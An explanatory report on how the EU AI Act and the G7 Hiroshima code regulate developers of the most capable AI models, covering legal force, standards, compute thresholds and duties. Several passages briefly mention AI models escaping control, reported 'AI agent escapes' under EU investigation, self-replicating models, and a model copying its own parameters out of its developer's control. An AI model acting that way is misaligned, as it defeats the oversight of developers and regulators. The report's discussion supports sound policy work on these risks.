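# AI safety frameworks in the European Union and the G7: what they cover, what they require and whether they bind developers

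## The kinds of rule involved and what it means for one to bind

Since 2023 the European Union and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, have each written safety rules for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The EU's rules are law, set out in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The G7's rules are a voluntary code of conduct dating from October 2023. A company can show how it follows the code by answering a common questionnaire and having its answers published.

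In early December 2026, much of this is still new or unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated by the Parliament's researchers on 21 October 2026, only one technical standard has so far gained legal effect under the Act, and it does not cover general-purpose models. No fine on a model developer has become public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from 4 December, describes plans for formal proceedings against the two companies, but a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) states that there has been no sanction so far. For the G7, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 company reports for the first round, which began in February 2025.

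Whether a rule changes what a developer must do depends a good deal on the kind of text it appears in. The EU alone uses four kinds, which differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Providers, models and systemic risk

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider's home country makes no difference under the text issued at adoption (Council of the EU, 2024). A Californian company that offers its model to customers in Germany is a provider on the same terms as Mistral AI in Paris.

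A general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Act distinguishes models from systems, roughly as one might distinguish an engine from the car around it. Its longest chapter, on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, concerns systems, while the duties of the leading AI developers are in a much shorter chapter on models. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, an exclusion that came into dispute in autumn 2026.

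Developers of some GPAI models have extra duties because their models pose "systemic risk", which is the risk of harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products that rely on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the AI. The legal definition covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. In practice, a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

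### Five kinds of text

An EU *regulation* is the strongest of the instruments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, amend and adopt it. It then applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. The AI Act went through this process between 2021 and 2024. It lets the Commission amend certain parts without new legislation, including the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for systemic risk, but any other change requires a new law. Parliament and the Council passed one in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

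A provider that ignores the Act breaks the law. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for GPAI models, and the Act treats the Office and the Commission as the same authority. According to the Commission, the Office can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

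A law of this kind states aims but does not specify most of the engineering. For instance, providers of models with systemic risk must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the article does not define "adequate". EU product law has dealt with this gap in much the same way since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman. Legislation sets only "essential requirements", and *harmonised standards* supply the technical detail.

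Experts, not legislators, write these standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, are associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, draws its experts from industry, academia and wider society. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. The Commission sends the two bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover. The experts draft the standard while Commission officials observe. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

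With the citation comes the "presumption of conformity". If a provider follows the cited standard, the authorities must take it that the provider meets the duties which the standard covers, and the job of proving otherwise falls to them. Without the presumption, it is up to the provider to make the case. (The 2024 text gives the same effect to "common specifications", which the Commission may write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.)

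The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a cited standard addresses. EN 18286, the only standard with a citation, sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures by which a company that provides AI systems keeps its own work in order. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a broader suite, and following it gives a provider no presumption on matters such as human oversight or the quality of training data. The presumption also begins only when the citation takes effect. According to the chronology in Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October, so a company that rebuilt its procedures around EN 18286 in August had no presumption for another two months or so. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI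 Act compliance*, adamleonsmith counts this among the most widely misunderstood ideas in EU product law.

A provider may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then prove compliance another way, which can cost more. Under the 2024 text, for example, a company that sells high-risk biometric systems may assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

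GPAI models have no harmonised standard yet, so for now a *code of practice* partly takes its place. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after several months of work with the AI Office and a drafting group from many sectors, according to Mondaq. Joining is voluntary. Under the Act, a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but a provider that does not join must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

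*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. Meta, the best-known company not to sign, has the same statutory duties as the signatories but no ready-made way of proving that it meets them. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof does not shift.

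*Commission guidelines* set out how the European Commission interprets the Act. One set, for GPAI providers, covers when a model counts as general-purpose, when it counts as having systemic risk, and who its provider is, as the Commission had announced in advance. Guidelines create no new duties, and the EU's Court of Justice, which reviews the Commission's decisions, may read the law differently. Ignoring them is still a practical risk for a provider, because the Commission also opens the investigations. Guidelines can also arrive after the rule they explain. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026, but the guidance on it is still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

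An *intergovernmental code of conduct* is outside this legal order. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part) is a forum for governments that cannot legislate and has no inspectors. Its Hiroshima Process, named after the city where the leaders met in 2023, produced a code of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The governments then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on public policy, for a way to monitor who takes up the code, and the OECD runs a questionnaire for this purpose. A developer faces no penalty under the code for leaving the questionnaire blank, or for filling it in and then acting otherwise. Unlike the G7's Code of Conduct, the EU's similarly named Code of Practice is based on statutory duties that apply whether or not a company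 signs.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

In ordinary legal usage a rule binds if breaking it breaks the law. That is too coarse a test for whether the rule changes what a developer actually does. It helps to split the matter into three questions:

1. Is there a legal duty?
2. Does the text name an act that an outsider could check?
3. Can someone detect a failure and impose a consequence?

Legal force, penalties and ease of checking often don't go together. From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of GPAI models had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission could not yet fine them. Some of the duties are also easier to check than others. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, and anyone can check online whether a company has done so, though whether the summary is detailed enough is a separate question. Providers of the most capable models must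 also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and two competent engineers could disagree about whether a company had done that. Under the G7 code, no law obliges anyone to report to the OECD, but it is very easy to check whether a company has reported, because its report is either public or not.

Toys are a useful example because the EU regulates them on the same general plan as AI and the danger is easy to picture. EU law forbids the sale of toys for children under three if they have parts small enough to choke on. Manufacturers have this legal duty whether or not they use a standard, but the duty alone is hard to apply because people can disagree about how small is too small. The harmonised standard EN 71-1 therefore provides a test using a short cylinder, a little over three centimetres across, that represents a small child's throat. If a part fits entirely inside without being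 squeezed, the toy fails. Inspectors do this simple test on toys they take from ordinary shops, and national authorities can order a dangerous toy off the shelves and penalise the company responsible.

A manufacturer that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity. It may use its own method instead, but an outside body must then examine the toy before it goes on sale. The toy must be safe whether or not the manufacturer follows the standard. Similarly, the AI Act's requirements are binding, but developers can meet them without following the standards under it.

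Without the law, using the cylinder would be only a trade custom. Careful makers would keep using it, and careless ones would risk losing a few customers. Without the cylinder, the law and the inspectors would remain, but experts would have to argue over each case, and the manufacturer usually knows its own product better than the inspector does. Without the inspectors, the rule would be just as clear and compulsory, but a breach might go unnoticed until a child choked.

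AI models are harder to check than toys. An inspector can buy a toy and measure its parts, which are the same size whoever holds them. An advanced model's most worrying abilities may show up only when skilled people look for them, and the company that built it holds much of the evidence. That is presumably one reason the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. There is also no agreed test for AI models like the cylinder used to check toy parts. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked CEN and CENELEC to write any for such models.

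## 2023: the G7 agrees a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI

The G7 took up the subject because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. ChatGPT had been public for about five months when the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April 2023. The Spokesman-Review reported that the risks under discussion included privacy, copyright infringement and information leaks. Three weeks later, at the summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, to discuss generative AI by the end of the year.

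Within two weeks the EU and the United States were also planning a code of conduct. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, thought a draft could be ready within weeks, according to Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The two sides planned to present it to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal and then encourage companies to sign up, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023).

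Vestager called for a voluntary code because legislation was too slow. The AI Act was still under negotiation and would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "obviously way too late", Blenkinsop reported in *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*. The forecast was about right, since the duties for general-purpose models came a little over two years later and their enforcement a little over three.

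### What governments feared, and why they chose a voluntary text

That spring, some people equated the risks of AI with those of pandemics or nuclear war, according to Reuters. The G7 governments' own worries were more everyday. The OECD sent them a questionnaire and published the results in September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Canada's Privacy Commissioner told members of parliament that disinformation ranked first, followed by copyright and then privacy, and that bias and discrimination were also among the top risks (openparliament.ca).

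The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 contains much the same list, with security and safety near the end. It also describes a code for developers as "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving fast.

The code was voluntary partly for speed and partly because the governments did not agree on whether to legislate. The EU was writing a strict law, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. The ministers' statement accommodates both approaches by letting each jurisdiction apply the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a mixture. Věra Jourová, a European Commission vice-president, called the code a bridge until regulation was in place, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents it as an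 international complement to the binding rules of the AI Act.

### From ten draft principles to eleven actions

The September statement contained ten draft principles of one line each. By October there were eleven, and the European Commission took public comments on them until 20 October, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023 welcomed the finished texts and called on developers to commit to the code. Japan's own consultation on the draft principles closed on 5 November, six days after the leaders' statement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023).

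In those eight weeks the list became broader and, in places, looser. The draft's first principle covered safety measures before deployment, while the final version covers the whole life of a system. The final list also added an eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property. But it called for watermarking only "where technically feasible", and it replaced "alignment with" recognised technical standards with adopting them "where appropriate".

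The leaders approved two documents with nearly identical headings. The shorter, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, is meant to apply, where relevant, to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI. The longer, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, addresses developers and adds detail, such as a list of risks to test for and the contents of a transparency report. The code is weaker on one point, the transparency of training data. The principles call for support for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code lists transparency only as an example of what a developer's data measures "could include".

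On 1 December 2023 the G7 ministers combined both texts with the OECD's report and some joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". Their statement added a twelfth principle, on responsible use and digital literacy, which applies to all AI actors but is not part of the code. The ministers also cited the result as proof that "democracies can act quickly".

### What the eleven actions ask for

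Action 1, the longest, covers testing. Developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", using both internal and independent external tests. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments and at "several checkpoints", particularly before release, and keep records that let someone trace the data and decisions behind a system.

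The code lists seven kinds of risk that deserve attention:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
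- chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city"

The code's list of risks has weapons and hacking at the top and disinformation, the governments' top concern in the OECD survey, near the bottom, though the text does not say that the order is a ranking. Neither the September draft nor the Guiding Principles contain such a list, so the G7 first spelled out in the code the dangers that now dominate safety work on the most capable models.

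Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The code also encourages them to let outsiders report problems, for instance by paying bounties. Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies, governments, researchers and the public. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify which authority should receive the report.

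Under action 3 of the code, a company should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases", covering the system's limitations, its effects on society and the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming. Under action 5, it should write, disclose and regularly update its risk management policies, and train staff in them.

Action 6 covers digital and physical security, including the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under Action 7, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques that help people recognise AI-generated content. Under Action 11, they should manage the quality of their training data, limit harmful bias and respect privacy and copyright.

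The remaining three actions concern where developers put their money and effort. Developers should give priority to safety research (action 8) and to AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", such as climate, health and education (action 9), and they should contribute to international technical standards (action 10). These actions are hard to breach. For example, a developer with a single project on climate modelling could plausibly claim to follow action 9, because the code sets no minimum.

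### Who and what the code covers

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", which include "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. This definition of the code's scope is close to circular. The code sets no computing-power threshold like the one in the AI Act, no capability test and no minimum number of users, and no official decides which systems qualify.

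In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition of the most advanced AI systems so that the text could keep up with the technology. They also point out that this leaves it unclear whether to judge systems by computing power, the size and quality of the dataset or the kinds of input and output. A fixed threshold would have become outdated, but without one a developer can decide for itself that its model is not among the most advanced.

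Organisations far from the frontier of AI development have also volunteered to report on how they apply the code. The first 17 to publish a report included Fayston Preparatory School, OpenAI and Google, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

Any organisation that develops advanced AI may endorse the code, including universities and public bodies. The code addresses only developers, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa note, so it does not cover a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The Guiding Principles, however, are meant to apply to the bank "when and as applicable". The code is wider than the AI Act in one respect, as it covers design and development as well as release and does not share the Act's exclusion for models still in research or prototyping.

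### Testing and security under the three questions

None of the eleven actions creates a legal duty. The code describes itself as "voluntary guidance" and uses "must" only for states, which must respect international human rights law. For developers it uses "should" or "are encouraged to", and it uses "should" even for obeying the law. The word "appropriate" occurs more than thirty times in eight pages, mostly to qualify what developers should do.

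An outsider could only partly check whether a developer had complied with the code's provisions on testing. Someone with access could establish whether external testers had examined a model before release and whether records of the tests existed. But the code does not specify how many testers there should be, how independent they should be, or how much of the model they should see. It says developers should pay attention to the seven kinds of risk "as appropriate", so a company may conclude that one of them is not relevant to its model.

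The testing is meant to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", a term that the code also leaves undefined. In its pilot questionnaire on the code, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the OECD asked each organisation how it defined or classified types of risk, and gave "unreasonable risks" as an example. Developers can respond differently to the same test result and still say that they have followed action 1. For example, if two developers each found that a new model gave a beginner some help with making a pathogen, one might consider the risk unreasonable and delay the release for six months, while the other might add a filter and release the model the next day.

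The code is somewhat more concrete about security. Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, and have a process for managing vulnerabilities and a programme to detect insider threats. An auditor could check for each of these on site. It is harder to judge whether they are adequate, because the environment must be "appropriately secure" and cybersecurity should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". For insider threats, the standard is the protection that a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. That is sensible for a company with good security, but a company that guards its secrets badly can guard its weights equally badly and still be consistent with the text.

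In either case, outsiders have no right to inspect the developer. In 2023 the G7 promised only to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", which led to the OECD's questionnaire. If a developer skips its tests, the most likely way for anyone to find out is through a leak or an accident, and the only penalty is embarrassment. Breaches of Action 3 are easier to detect because anyone can see that a transparency report is missing, at least if the developer accepts that the release was "significant".

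### The argument over a voluntary code

The G7 finished the code just over five months after the Hiroshima summit. A treaty or a set of matching national laws would have taken longer. It is unclear what the speed achieved, because the code may not have changed what companies do.

A better argument for the code is that it gave countries with very different legal systems a text they could all accept. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the G7 members' rules and found that they overlapped a good deal with the code, even though the EU and Canada were pursuing broad legislation while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter or sector-by-sector rules. A company that operates in all these places has an interest in a common baseline. Inflection AI, an American developer, made this case in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, arguing that the code builds on promises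 companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and extends them beyond the United States.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa also argue that a voluntary code can gain force indirectly. Customers can write it into contracts, courts can consider it when deciding whether a developer was negligent, and governments can copy it into their own rules. Japan has built the G7 principles into its *AI Guidelines for Business*, which are also voluntary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa base their point about contracts and courts on experience with soft law in general, since the code was only about a year old when they wrote.

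They also think the code could provide a shared vocabulary, so that a word such as "incident" would mean the same in Japan as in the EU. This is still mostly a hope, since the code has no glossary, and they recommend adding one. Overall, they conclude that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and they add that nothing guarantees companies will adhere to soft law on AI in general.

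The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects to relying on the code alone. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, it called the Hiroshima Process "critical progress" and welcomed the first company reports, but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

Many of the code's supporters in 2023 also expected law to follow, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Vestager wanted safeguards for the years before the AI Act, Jourová described the code as a bridge, and the G7 asked developers to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The case for a stopgap is strong where a law is on the way, as it was in the EU. Where no law follows, weaknesses that were tolerable for two or three years become permanent, and a government can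 cite the code as a reason not to legislate.

The G7 could have reduced the problem by tightening the code, which it called a "living document" and promised to review and update as necessary. CAIDP's list of the process's official documents, which has entries up to December 2025, includes no revised version.

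## 2021 to 2024: the AI Act gains duties for the most capable models

While the G7 settled on a voluntary code, the EU's negotiators argued over whether the AI Act should regulate models. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on models. It sorted AI by the risk of its uses into "unacceptable", "high" and "limited", according to the European Parliament. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because their risk depended on what people later used them for.

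### How models entered a law about uses

Provisions on general-purpose AI began to appear in drafts of the AI Act in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a record of the drafting. At first, these provisions still based duties on how a system might be used. The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, included a new Article 4b on general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, and it let the Commission adjust the requirements later, as a Council of the EU paper from the 2023 negotiations explains.

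The Parliament had six more months to react to ChatGPT and went further. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), its June 2023 position introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text and gave developers of such models duties regardless of risk category. These duties would apply even if nobody used the model for a high-risk purpose.

By late October the two sides seemed close to a tiered compromise. Spain, then chairing the Council, proposed stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. Several governments, including France's and Germany's, opposed even that, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in November.

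France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology. Developers would have to publish documents describing their models, called model cards, but would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's best-known developers of foundation models.

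The three governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. Many harms do arise from how a model is applied. A general-purpose model, for example, does not harm job applicants until an employer uses it to sort applications. But the employer cannot see how the developer trained the model, and usually cannot retrain it. If the model can also help someone attack a power grid, the developer is in the best position to find that out before release.

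The three governments did not prevail. If they had, the EU's rules for models would have looked much like the G7 code, which was then three weeks old. The final talks began on 6 December 2023, and the negotiators dealt with models in the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have won, although the result kept Spain's idea of a stricter upper tier and allowed codes as a way to show compliance. The Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

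### Which models count as posing systemic risk

Under Article 51, a GPAI model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act leaves the Commission to specify tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities. In the meantime, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. The Commission must adjust this figure when necessary to keep up with the technology. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

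The second route, designation, is for models that the shortcut misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria set out in an annex to the Act, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. According to the European Commission, the criteria also include the number of users and the model's access to tools, so a fairly small model could qualify if it has a great many users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

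*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition. Companies book computing power well before they use it, so the Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Commission should therefore hear about a very large model during training or earlier. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the company.

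The provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, they stop from the day it informs the provider. The duties can return if the facts change or the provider's information proves misleading.

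In the Commission's view, a provider cannot avoid the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards, because the risks are still there and someone must keep assessing them. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might not qualify for that tier. The Commission's reading seems more cautious, since safeguards can fail, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

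Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would show outsiders which companies have the extra duties.

### Working out whether a model is over the threshold

A language model learns from tokens, which are pieces of text often about as long as a short word. For each token, a standard model performs roughly six operations per parameter: two as the text passes forward through the network and four as corrections pass back. This gives a rule of thumb, which the Commission's guidelines also use:

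compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take two models that each train on 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion:

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
- 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model comes to a little under two-thirds of the threshold and the larger one to more than three and a half times it. A model trained on this much text reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

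A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One example in the guidelines uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

The rule of thumb works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but it overstates the total for the many recent models that use only some of them. It also leaves out computation that the law includes. The legal count is cumulative, so it covers fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. If a company generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the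 computation used to generate all 100. The 70-billion-parameter model could cross the threshold in this way without training on any more ordinary text.

Providers need not count other computation, such as safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Their estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

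### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Compute has practical advantages. It combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and developers can estimate it before training. Using it also doesn't require agreement on what "intelligence" or "capability" means. The European Commission nevertheless calls it an imperfect proxy.

The main problem with using training compute as the measure is that developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Hacker and colleagues point to rapid advances in computational efficiency and in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A model from 2026 may therefore do more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. A small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities by imitating it, which takes little compute, and the compute used to train the large model does not count. The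 measure also excludes the computation a model uses after release, although many models now give better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Because it is fixed, it will over time include models that are well behind the most advanced. Their providers can use the rebuttal procedure, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 would presumably have a better chance than one at 10^26.

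A model wrongly left out of the upper tier is harder to correct for than one wrongly included, because its provider has little reason to come forward. According to the guidelines, only the compute threshold, or a large modification of a model already in the upper tier, currently triggers the duty to notify. A developer with a very efficient model just under 10^25 FLOP could have the other duties of the upper tier, because the model's capabilities match the best, but no duty to tell the Commission that it exists, so the Commission would have to find it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) was early to ask whether every GPAI model has to be evaluated for systemic risk, and how the AI Office would spread its scarce staff and money over so many.

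Hacker and colleagues also object to how the Act defines systemic risk, a problem that a better threshold would not fix. The Act limits the term to risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and smaller models can also do widespread harm, and the scholars cite image models, far from the frontier, that people use to make fake nudes. They add that a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. They would have the law recognise systemic risk wherever it occurs and say openly that only some providers have the extra duties, for instance to spare small firms or to make enforcement manageable.

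That would make the law clearer. It would not necessarily change which companies have to act, since the paper accepts that a compute threshold can be a legitimate way to choose them.

### The duties themselves

All providers of GPAI models have the basic duties in Article 53, whether or not their models pose systemic risk. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of genuinely open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless their models pose systemic risk.

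Article 55 adds four binding duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These duties overlap substantially with the G7 code's voluntary actions on testing, incidents and security.

The duty to evaluate a model includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which the provider must document. An inspector could ask for the records and see whether any tests took place. Judging whether the tests were good enough is harder, because the Act sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, and Article 55 does not require an outside tester. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and for internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". A company could read "as appropriate" as permission to do all the testing itself. The European Commission has also said it will take into account that outside evaluators are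 still few and may use inconsistent methods.

The broadest duty requires a provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development, release and use. The Commission interprets this duty as lasting from the start of the main training run to the end of the model's life. The article does not define how much risk is acceptable, or require a provider to cancel a release if the risk is too high. Suppose a company finds that its model lets a competent hacker break into hospital networks in half the usual time. The company must mitigate this risk, but the article does not specify whether a filter that blocks nine attempts in ten is enough.

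Providers must also track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", which could be read as two days or two weeks. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

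This addition matters because a stolen model may do no visible harm for months. But the definition seems to exclude a near miss that harmed nobody and breached no security, even if it revealed a dangerous tendency. *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the later Code of Practice left unanswered.

The fourth duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure to an "adequate" level. According to the European Commission, this is meant to prevent theft, misuse and the wider consequences of a malfunction. The article does not specify which attackers the provider should prepare for, so companies could spend very different sums and each call the result adequate. Locked server rooms and good passwords may keep out an ordinary criminal, but they would do little against a foreign intelligence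 service with a paid informant on the staff.

All four duties are law, so they pass the first of the three tests for whether a rule binds. They do less well on the second, because an outsider with access could check that a company had test records, a process for incidents and a security programme, but would need more detail than Article 55 gives to judge them. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail.

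### Which models and modifiers count

The Commission's guidelines clarify who has any of these duties. The Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. In the Commission's view, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk and roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

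The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to the comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had looked at were research projects by universities and non-profit groups.

The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the chapter even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. Chess programs and weather models are also outside it. A model that misses the criterion can still be covered if it is unusually versatile.

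The language requirement can leave a model with potentially dangerous biological abilities outside the chapter. ESM3, for example, works with proteins and does not produce ordinary language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could bring it into the upper tier by reading "generality" more broadly, or could revise the guidelines to cover models that do many different tasks within one specialised field. Neither step would require new legislation.

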